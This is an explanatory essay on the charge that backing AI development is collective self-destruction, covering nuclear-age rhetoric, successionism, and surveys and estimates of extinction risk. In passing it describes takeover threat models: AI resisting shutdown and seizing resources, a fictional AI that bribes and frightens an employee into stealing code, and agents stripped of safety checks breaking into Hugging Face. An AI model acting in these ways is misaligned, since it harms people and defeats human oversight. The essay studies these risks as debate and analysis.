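# Is Supporting AI Development Collective Self-Destruction? How the Accusation Is Made and Assessed

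## What critics mean when they call AI development self-destruction

Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) say that supporters of AI development, meaning the companies and people who build, fund or argue for more capable AI, are helping humanity destroy itself. This charge goes beyond common complaints about AI, such as lost jobs or fake videos. It concerns machines that do not exist yet, and its most severe version holds that completing them would kill everyone.

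Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, regards superintelligence as lethal. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines the term as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in everything of strategic importance, including economic, scientific and military work.

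Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future, even if people survive. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. People often give theirs without a date or a precise outcome, which makes the figures hard to compare. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, from September 2026, includes two examples. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton considered a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", though he has also called all such numbers wild guesses. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has given 10–25% for a civilizational catastrophe, a vaguer outcome with no deadline.

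The argument that superintelligence could kill everyone goes roughly as follows. According to MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025), machine ability has no ceiling at the human level. An AI that can do AI research could help build its own successor, so the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. Developers train a modern system as a large neural network instead of writing its goals line by line, and the result is close to a black box that may pursue goals nobody chose. Most goals would leave no room for people if a powerful enough AI pursued them, because almost any project goes better with more energy, more material and nobody able to switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares maintain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humans would lose badly if a conflict followed. The AI would not need to hate anyone for this to happen. Skeptics dispute every step, and the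 argument depends on all of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who both work at MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, no matter who built it, if it were built with anything like present methods and understanding. The title leaves out that last condition. They want development halted immediately.

Milder statements of the danger have much wider support. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. The signatures matter to the charge of self-destruction because the signatories can hardly claim they were unaware of the risk.

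### Suicide, roulette and threats

Yudkowsky and Soares use the bluntest words. Soares wrote in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, published on their book's website in 2025, that society will not stop a "reckless suicide race" if it does not know that one is happening. He was responding to allies who wanted to talk about job loss or AI-assisted bioterrorism because those sound less alarming. Soares thinks this is dishonest, and also unnecessary because he has met elected officials who were already more worried about superintelligence than about terrorists. The book's British publisher used the phrase "a global suicide bomb" in its description of Yudkowsky and Soares. This is arguably the better image, since a suicide bomb also kills people who did not choose to die.

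Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, compares AI development to Russian roulette. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, with $30 million from donors, according to Fortune (2025). His announcement, *Introducing LawZero*, describes a family driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with no guardrails and an incredible prize at the top. He wrote that he was moved by love of the children "with whose future we are currently playing Russian Roulette". The press has since quoted him as saying roulette "with humanity". The 2025 wording is more pointed because children have not agreed to play and because "we" includes Bengio, whose research helped make today's systems possible.

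Accusing someone of playing Russian roulette is different from accusing them of suicide. The player will probably survive the first pull of the trigger, but is wrong to take the chance at all. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, used the same image in February 2026 to criticize governments. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on earth. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, resigning from Anthropic, wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

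An odd version of the accusation comes from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who doubts the danger. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, published a day after Coxon's post, he accused the company's staff of announcing that they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping. He was reacting to two Anthropic employees who had publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could cause human extinction. "Threatened" overstates what they said. A threat announces something the speaker means to do, but these two acknowledged a risk, and neither used the word "weapon" in the posts that Newport quotes.

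Newport does not think that agents built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) can become superintelligent on their own. The next day, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he added that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, though he asserts this more than he argues for it. An LLM agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly sends the model a description of its goal and situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, and records the result. Millions of programmers use such agents without trouble. Newport mainly objects to agents that a company has given hacking tools, stripped of refusals and safety checks, and left to run for days unsupervised.

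Newport's example is a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He calls the experiment negligent and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from work of this kind. Bengio is more alarmed by the incident. In CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, from November 2026, he says it made him think things could go wrong sooner than he had estimated.

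Newport's version of the charge can hold even if superintelligence is impossible, because he blames the companies for the damage they do while pursuing it and for their willingness to take a risk they believe is real. People similarly blame a man who pulls the trigger of a gun he wrongly thinks is loaded.

### Words from the nuclear age

Nearly all of this vocabulary comes from earlier discussion of nuclear weapons. People began to talk about humanity killing itself in the 1950s, not right after Hiroshima. At first, according to *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, they saw atomic bombs as much more powerful weapons for states to use against each other. The philosopher Bertrand Russell did write in 1945 that "we shall all perish" without some common sense, but the worst case he went on to describe concerned large cities.

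The hydrogen bomb changed that. Its test at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, spread radioactive dust over a far wider area than people had thought possible and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, issued on 9 July 1955 by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists, asked: "Shall we put an end to the human race: or shall mankind renounce war?" It said that renouncing war could lead to "a new Paradise" and warned that the alternative was the risk of "universal death". Experts considered the worst results possible, it said, but none would call them certain. It added that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". One of the Anthropic employees who answered Coxon in 2026 made nearly the same remark about senior colleagues.

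The philosopher John Somerville thought it was a lie to call a nuclear conflict a "war". He argued that most of humanity had always survived its wars, and that one side could win them. *Octogenarian Coined 'Omnicide' During Lifelong Push for Peace*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times profile, credits him with coining "omnicide" as a replacement because he wanted a word that went beyond "suicide" and "genocide". The word now means the killing of all or almost all humans, and critics of AI can use it because it covers killing that nobody intends.

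Political leaders were also describing nuclear war as suicide by the time the journalist Jonathan Schell examined its effects on the planet in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). Schell quotes President Carter's farewell address on the ruins of a civilization that "had committed suicide". He complains that leaders treated four outcomes as one: the annihilation of the warring nations, the end of civilization, the extinction of humanity and the death of all life. Talk of P(doom) similarly blurs different outcomes. Schell also supplied the gambling argument, reasoning that the risk of extinction may be a small fraction but the stake is infinite, and so "we have no right to gamble".

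Schell also saw a problem with the word "suicide". He wrote that extinction would be suicide for whoever brought it about, but nobody was proposing that everyone on earth should volunteer to die. One or two countries were claiming a right to endanger all the others and their descendants, which he called "a principle of aggression by a few against all". Much the same objection applies to AI. "Self-destruction" implies that humanity is a single person taking their own life, but a small number of people build the most advanced systems, and most others are, in Bengio's analogy, passengers in the car.

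Critics also compare AI development to the nuclear arms race. The 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto predicted that both sides would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as war broke out, whatever they had promised in peacetime, because a side without them would lose to one that had them. Stuart Russell believes that every chief executive of a leading AI company would like to disarm but that none can do it alone, since competitors would take the company's place and investors would remove the executive.

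AI differs from the hydrogen bomb in its purpose. Governments built the bomb to kill people, or to frighten others with the prospect. Companies build AI because it does useful work, and they hope for large gains in medicine and productivity. If it kills everyone, that will be the opposite of what they wanted. Critics of AI therefore have to ask people to give up more. The 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto offered paradise as the reward for restraint, and giving up the bomb would have taken away almost nothing that people valued for its own sake. Stopping AI development would mean giving up its benefits, or at least waiting longer for them. Bengio himself expects great scientific advances from AI if people can learn to control it.

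In another respect, the comparison with nuclear weapons understates AI developers' responsibility, if the critics are right about the danger. Some fifty thousand nuclear warheads existed when Schell wrote, and they killed nobody as long as nobody fired them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building a superintelligence would itself bring about the disaster, without any further decision to use it. On that view, the engineer who completes it would cause deaths more directly than a nuclear weapons designer does.

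The evidence also differs. Schell could start from Hiroshima and weapons tests, and add up blast, fallout and damage to the ozone layer. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so AI's critics have to reason from theory and from early signs such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### The accused and their replies

Critics blame the companies and their chief executives first. The companies and executives say they are trapped in a race. Bengio rejected that excuse in September 2026 in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, saying that the race is "not a law of nature" and that companies that claim they would slow down if they could are able to do so. Two months later, he extended the blame to people who think of themselves as part of the solution, telling CBS News that even safety researchers inside the companies are contributing in some ways.

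The accusation covers investors because they supply the money and, if Stuart Russell is right, punish restraint. Bove cites forecasts of more than $600 billion in American capital spending on AI in 2026. Critics accuse governments of permitting the race, and Bengio, in his speech, accuses "a handful of companies and countries" of running it. Users play the smallest part. Newport endorses a call for consumers to boycott Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes sense only if subscriptions help keep the work going. People who campaign against regulation or for faster progress don't build AI and may not fund it, so the accusation can apply to them only through their influence on those who do.

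Supporters have four main replies. The first is that the danger is unreal. The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology* reports that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" on 14 September 2026. Others accept that there is some danger but say the likely gains in health, knowledge and wealth outweigh it. Many people inside AI companies answer that someone else, perhaps someone less careful, would build the same thing anyway. And some argue that delay also causes deaths, because people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might cure. For this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

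## Restating the accusation so that it can be tested

These replies answer different claims. President Trump could be wrong that the danger is a hoax while the engineers are right that someone else would build the same thing anyway. To see which reply would defeat which claim, it helps to take apart a typical sentence: "People who campaign for faster AI development are helping humanity destroy itself."

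Campaigners are a hard case for the critics because their influence is indirect. A critic who wants to make the accusation stick may have to establish as many as five premises:

1. Danger: continued development carries a substantial chance of existential catastrophe.
2. Benefits: the benefits of development, together with the dangers of not building, do not outweigh that chance.
3. Consent: the people exposed to the danger have not accepted it.
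4. Contribution: the supporters' conduct raises the danger.
5. Knowledge: the supporters know all this, or should.

The claim that supporters of AI development are helping humanity harm itself assumes that the development is dangerous, that its benefits do not justify the danger, and that supporters help bring it about. Without the premise about benefits, the claim would apply equally to a surgeon who performs a risky but necessary operation. Without the premise about contribution, supporters would only be favoring something that was going to happen anyway. A critic who says that supporters wrong other people must also show that those people have not accepted the risk, because a mountaineer does not usually wrong a partner who chose to come along. To blame supporters, the critic must also show that they knew about the harm. Few people think that doctors who bled patients with fevers were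 wicked, even though bleeding probably made many patients worse, because the doctors did not know this.

Read literally, the example sentence is only the mildest of these charges, though most listeners will still hear blame in it. It includes no claim about consent or knowledge, and people can help with something unknowingly, as when a neighbor holds the door for someone he doesn't realize is a burglar.

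Trump denies the danger. Supporters who point to AI's likely gains, and those who say that delay causes deaths, dispute the premise about benefits. Those who say "someone else would build it" deny the premise about contribution. None of the four replies addresses consent, which is odd because much of the critics' anger is about it.

Supporters have the easier task logically, because they need to defeat only one premise. A person can also consistently find every premise likely and still doubt the accusation as a whole. Suppose someone is 80% confident in each premise. If the premises were independent, that person should be about 51% confident in the charge of self-harm, which uses three of them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and only 33% confident in the charge that uses all five. The premises aren't independent, since someone who thinks the danger is large is more likely to believe that the benefits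 don't outweigh it, so the right figures are probably higher.

"Substantial" has no fixed threshold. With about eight billion people alive, even a 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a chance small enough to ignore when little is at stake might be far too high here.

### Which AI?

"AI development" can mean a program that helps radiologists find tumors, the chatbots people use today, or a superintelligence built in the next few years. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares call themselves "ardent fans of most technology" and say that humanity should build superintelligence someday, after learning much more. So in a loose sense, they support AI development themselves.

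Both sides can exploit this ambiguity by switching from one kind of AI to another partway through an argument. A critic might start from someone's enthusiasm for medical software and end by accusing them of helping to kill everyone. A supporter might answer an argument against superintelligence by asking why the critic wants cancer patients to die.

The kinds are connected, though. Chatbot subscriptions help to pay for the next model, and one general model may both read scans and write code for its successor. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which society forbids AGI to affect people without their consent but lets narrower systems operate freely. One of these narrower systems, which produces content for social media, bribes and frightens an employee of an AGI company into stealing the AGI's code, and everyone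 eventually dies. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it illustrates how hard it might be to police such a boundary, which Critch and Tsimerman admit is always a judgment call. A critic may be right that supporting chatbots hastens superintelligence, but that claim needs its own argument, because calling both "AI" doesn't establish the link.

"Faster" is also vague. Campaigning to speed up approval of diagnostic software is very different from campaigning against safety tests for the most advanced models. A stricter version of the example sentence would be less catchy, but people could argue about whether it is true. It would be that people who campaign for superintelligence to be built soon, with anything like present methods, are raising the chance that it kills everyone.

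### Suicide, recklessness and harm to others

People who attempt suicide intend to die. One test of whether someone intends a result is whether they would regard the plan as a failure without it. Someone who takes an overdose in order to die and wakes up in hospital has failed. If OpenAI builds a superintelligence and everybody survives, nobody there will think the project has gone wrong. By this test, hardly any supporter of AI is attempting suicide. Soares's phrase "suicide race" describes how the race looks to someone who already accepts his forecast, and developers who accepted it too would presumably stop taking part.

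Recklessness is a better fit because it doesn't require anyone to want the harm. Under the Model Penal Code (1962), a template many American states have borrowed from, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". This definition contains three of the five premises. The risk must be substantial (danger), there must be no good enough reason to take it (benefits), and the person must be aware of it (knowledge). The knowledge premise includes "or should" to cover negligence, the lesser fault of failing to notice such a risk when one should have.

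People also judge recklessness partly by who might get hurt. Many would let an adult climb a cliff without a rope but would stop the climber from kicking rocks onto a path below. If the critics are right about the danger, an engineer building superintelligence would be risking both their own life and other people's. Supporters sometimes point out that they and their children would die too. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but it does little to protect everyone else.

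### Can humanity do anything to itself?

"Self-destruction" requires a self. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups really are agents. Any agent, including a group, needs a picture of how the world is, goals, and the capacity to act on both. A company can meet these conditions because it has procedures for settling on a view and a budget for acting on it. People waiting at a bus stop don't meet them, even if they all want the same bus.

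Adding up everyone's opinions is not enough to create an agent. List and Pettit discuss a puzzle about majority voting that applies neatly to AI. Imagine three people who vote on three statements:

| | Superintelligence would probably kill us | If so, we should not build it | We should not build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

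Each voter is consistent. Ben thinks the gamble is worth taking, and Chloe thinks the danger isn't real. Yet most of the voters think superintelligence would probably kill them, most think this would be a reason to stop, and most think they should go ahead. The group therefore looks suicidal from outside, although none of its members is. List and Pettit think a group needs some way to notice and repair such contradictions to count as an agent. A court or a cabinet may have one, but humanity has no body that can make and enforce decisions for everyone.

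This strengthens Schell's complaint about the word "suicide", since no agent called "humanity" exists that could have chosen the risk. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that if he weren't involved, he would ask why these people got to decide what happened to him. Yudkowsky and Soares waver over the wording, writing on the If Anyone Builds It website of humanity managing to "kill itself — or be murdered by a few mad scientists". The second description is much closer to their argument.

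Some people outside the companies share responsibility for AI development, since users pay for the products and voters in democracies could make AI a bigger issue than they do. But the shares are very unequal, and people with neither an internet connection nor a vote on AI policy have none. Saying "we are all doing this" assigns the people with the most control over the risk hardly more responsibility than anyone else.

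### Whose intention?

Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, sort possible omnicides by who, if anyone, means to kill. They leave out a slow disappearance through falling birth rates. They illustrate each of their five categories with a story:

- Nobody: robots gradually take over work and politics, solar panels replace crops because they are more profitable, and most people starve.
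- States: rival armies leave their borders to drones with fixed rules for retaliation, and small violations escalate into a world war.
- Institutions: robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a pathogen, having kept a vaccine for its staff.
- Individuals: small groups who want everyone dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works.
- AI itself: after the theft of the AGI's code, AI systems take power and eventually harvest the remaining people as raw material.

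Where a case fits more than one category, Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the earliest, so the categories don't overlap.

They use "intentional" broadly. If a government means to kill some enemy soldiers and the conflict spreads until almost everyone is dead, they classify the whole omnicide as intentional. They justify this by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. This may be a reasonable rule for courts, but it means that an "intentional omnicide" can be one that nobody wanted. The only story in which human beings want everyone dead is the one about individuals, who are plainly murderers, so none of the five stories is much like suicide.

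The categories also leave open how far the developers are at fault. A company that sold the drones, the robots or the simulated worlds could have been reckless in any of the stories. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would belong under AI if it killed people deliberately and under nobody if it killed them as a side effect, but whoever built it would be about equally guilty in both cases.

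### People who would accept being replaced

One motive that Critch and Tsimerman give their fictional terrorists is a wish for AI to make a fresh start without humanity's flaws. Some real people hold a much less violent version of this idea, called successionism, which is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humans. A successionist can agree with the critics that humans may disappear but deny that this would be a catastrophe.

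The most famous example comes secondhand, from reporters who interviewed two people who had been at Elon Musk's birthday party in July 2015. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page predicted at the party that humans would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete until the best won. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over digital life.

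Musk gave a harsher version under oath in 2026, while suing OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* quotes him as testifying that Page said it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans so long as AI survived. We have only Musk's word for this, and it suited his case. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk told the court OpenAI existed because of Page's insult, while OpenAI's lawyers put the lawsuit down to "sour grapes".

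In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres reports that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humans, but one sentence on social media is weak evidence that he meant this.

Richard Sutton has been much clearer. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, a method in which AI systems learn from rewards. In a 2015 talk he imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes his later statement that "we should not resist succession" and his belief that consciousness can continue "without meat humans".

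In September 2025 Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable: humanity has no unified view about how to run the world, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. The successors could be AI systems or technologically enhanced humans.

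The argument is weaker than Sutton thinks. Humanity can cooperate without a unified point of view. Every member of the United Nations, for example, has joined the treaty that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals. An inevitable event can also be terrible, and Sutton allowed that some of the possible outcomes are bad. Patel accepted all four steps, but objected that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing over power to them, even though Nazis are human. Sutton later said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with the question he asked in 2015, since people killed by an AI would not have agreed to the change.

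Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). The risks of AI are painful to think about, and people can relieve the pain by adopting an ideology in which humanity's replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. Sutton's interview contains elements of all three. But explaining why a belief spreads does not show that it is false, and someone could probably explain pessimism in a similar way.

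How bad replacement would be depends partly on what makes extinction bad. In 2025 Torres, who doubts that superintelligence will kill everyone, classified the possible views by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an "equivalence view", extinction is bad only to the extent that the process makes people suffer or cuts their lives short, so it need not be bad if a superintelligence used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children. On a "further-loss view", this would still be a disaster because of all the happiness, art and knowledge that would never exist. "Pro-extinctionists" think a world without humans would be better, for instance because human suffering would end, though most of them oppose killing anyone.

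Nearly everyone in all three camps can therefore agree that it would be horrific for a superintelligence to kill all eight billion people. They disagree about how much worse that would be than killing almost everyone, and so about how large the benefits would have to be to justify the risk.

"Extinction" is ambiguous as well. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, also by Torres, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Successionists accept terminal extinction without final extinction. Some would add that humanity has not been destroyed in that case, and Bostrom has defined "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI. Under that definition, the example sentence would be false even if every human died, as long as AI succeeded us.

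In reply to successionists, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they too care about nonhuman minds, including minds that run on computer chips. They object that a superintelligence built in a hurry would be a bad successor. It might not be conscious, and even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds, because most possible minds have no interest in tolerance or variety. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns every human for fuel and then fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, with nobody there to watch. They recommend backing off now and creating new kinds of minds later, with care.

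The reply works well against anyone who would welcome whatever AI comes first. It works less well against someone who expects greater intelligence to bring better values, because it relies on a disputed forecast of what a superintelligence would want. The argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone relies on the same forecast.

Other supporters hope for something between human survival and replacement. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the term "AI successionism" hides people who reject AI successors but want humans to become "posthumans", for example by uploading their minds to computers. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* places Altman in this group. In 2017 he wrote that humans could either start up digital intelligence and fade away or merge with it. Truthdig argues that the merger would itself be the end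 of our species. This seems too strong as a reading of the 2017 post, because Altman counted becoming close friends with a chatbot as one form of merging. However, he had said a year earlier that he would love to upload his brain.

People might also survive unchanged but lose control. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a leading AI company who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He does not prefer this outcome, but he thinks it is much better than everyone dying. The nickname for planning on such an outcome is "handoverism". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* reports that Jan Leike of Anthropic disavows it and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants humans to stay in control, but it doubts that any company has a workable alternative other than not building superintelligence. Permanent rule by a benevolent AI would not destroy humanity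 in the ordinary sense, but it would count as an existential catastrophe under the usual definition. Some people's P(doom) may therefore include a future that others in the industry regard as one of the better ones.

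## Judging how likely catastrophe is

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, divides the case for the first premise, danger, into three claims:

- Claim 1a: it is possible to build a machine that is vastly better than humans at whatever kinds of thinking help in taking over the world.
- Claim 1b: people could build one in the not-too-distant future.
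- Claim 2: unless its makers align it closely with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

Anyone who accepts all three claims should agree that building ever more capable AI without solving alignment risks disaster. But the claims don't establish how large the risk is, because claim 2 uses the word "may" and none of the three covers whether people could notice a hostile AI in time and stop it. A critic who wants to call the chance "substantial" needs further argument on both points.

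### Where people reject the argument

Häggström supports claim 1a by assuming that evolution, an imperfect process, probably left humans far below the highest possible intelligence, and that thinking is a form of information processing, which a computer could do as well as a brain. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals through people to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can only learn about the world through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that at some point a later model will be more intelligent than humans.

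Alexander's reply answers half of the objection. Claim 1a only requires machines to be better at certain things, such as hacking, planning and persuasion, so it doesn't matter whether these abilities add up to one quantity. Pinker's remark about experiments is harder to dismiss. AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but mathematics doesn't require experiments. A plan to overpower eight billion people would depend on many facts that nobody can work out by reasoning alone.

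Some also object that a chatbot can only produce text. Häggström answers that companies already give AI agents access to internet tools, and that an AI without robots could persuade or hire people to act for it. According to International Business Times, Hinton told the BBC that AI would be able to cause "complete chaos just by talking to people".

Häggström considers claim 1b the most open to reasonable debate. People who expect superintelligence to arrive soon point out that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, has grown exponentially. Alex Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November 2026 that an AI able to match the employees of an AI lab would arrive in 2027. The philosopher David Thorstad, cited at length in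 *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), expects growth to hit limits. He argues that smaller transistors are harder to make, that research productivity is falling, and that extraordinary claims about runaway intelligence need extraordinary evidence.

Rejecting claim 1b mostly means expecting the danger later, since the premise has no deadline. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some skeptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next thousand years. A long delay would still help the supporters' case by giving researchers more time to solve alignment.

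Claim 2 relies on two older ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis, which also appears in MIRI's argument, is that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Häggström adds that current models misbehave badly in experiments despite their developers' efforts.

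The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, though, and companies don't choose among those at random. A supporter can accept both theses and still expect models to turn out decent enough, because they learn from human writing and people then correct them thousands of times. Critics reply that nobody can yet inspect a model's goals well enough to know.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, David Klotz (2026) thinks alignment would not remove the danger. Horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million years without general intelligence, whereas *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already threatens itself. Klotz suspects that general intelligence creates such threats, so even a well-aligned AGI would have the same problem. The evidence for this is thin, because humans are the only generally intelligent species anyone can examine, and they haven't gone extinct.

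### How small disagreements become large ones

Suppose two invented people estimate three probabilities for this century. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have already happened.

| | Worried | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Its goals conflict with human survival or control | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| People fail to stop it | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 12% | 0.3% |

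The doubtful person thinks that superintelligence is possible and that it might not be friendly. The two people's estimates differ by a factor of less than three on each of the first two steps, and by a factor of six on the last. Because these differences multiply, the worried person's final estimate is 40 times as high.

Someone who can't decide between them might average their estimates. If one of the two must be right about every step, it makes sense to average the final figures, 12% and 0.3%, which gives about 6%. If each could be right about some steps and wrong about others, it makes more sense to average at each step and then multiply, which gives about 3.4%. Both results are much closer to "substantial" than 0.3% is. To end up near the doubtful person's figure, one has to be nearly sure that the worried person is wrong, not just find the doubtful person more convincing.

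Alex Bates made a more elaborate calculation of this kind in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. He warned that averages mislead when the uncertainty at each step spans several orders of magnitude, because a few high-risk possibilities dominate the result.

When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of its steps, anyone can make it look improbable by splitting it into more steps and giving each a modest probability. The table also covers only one route to disaster. Critch and Tsimerman's stories include omnicides in which no AI seeks power, and the probability of those would add to the total.

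### What researchers answer when asked

Katja Grace has led a survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues responded, about 15% of those invited. In answer to one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

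Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Of those who were pessimistic on balance, 59% still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

Grace's group surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024 and published the results in September 2026. This time more than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at at least 10%, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Even these newer answers predate most of the progress and all of the incidents that alarmed people in 2026.

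Critics of the survey say that people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer it, although people who find the topic silly and want to say so might be too, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions never specified how extinction would happen or what the hypothetical AI could do. Grace answers that it is worth having at least one survey on whether researchers are concerned about existential risk.

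Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes reading thousands of replies in which researchers wrote about their worries in their own words. Most of these worries were more immediate and social than extinction. This is compatible with Grace's results, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and never bring it up. But a person who learns only that "half of AI researchers see a 10% risk" may wrongly imagine a profession preoccupied with doom.

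Estimates depend at least as much on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard. They answered a question adapted from Grace's before the discussion began. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of chatbots given the 2023 question word for word. Chatbots learn from what people write, so their 10% probably reflects the human debate rather than an independent judgment.

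### Individual estimates

Well-known people often sound as if they agree or disagree more than they do. The table includes estimates that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) attributes to Irving and Williams. It also includes Nanda's estimate, from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Shlegeris's, as quoted by Wennerberg.

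| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | A decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Civilizational catastrophe | Not stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | Not stated |
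| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Buck Shlegeris, safety researcher | About 20% | AI misalignment makes normal life impossible | One year |

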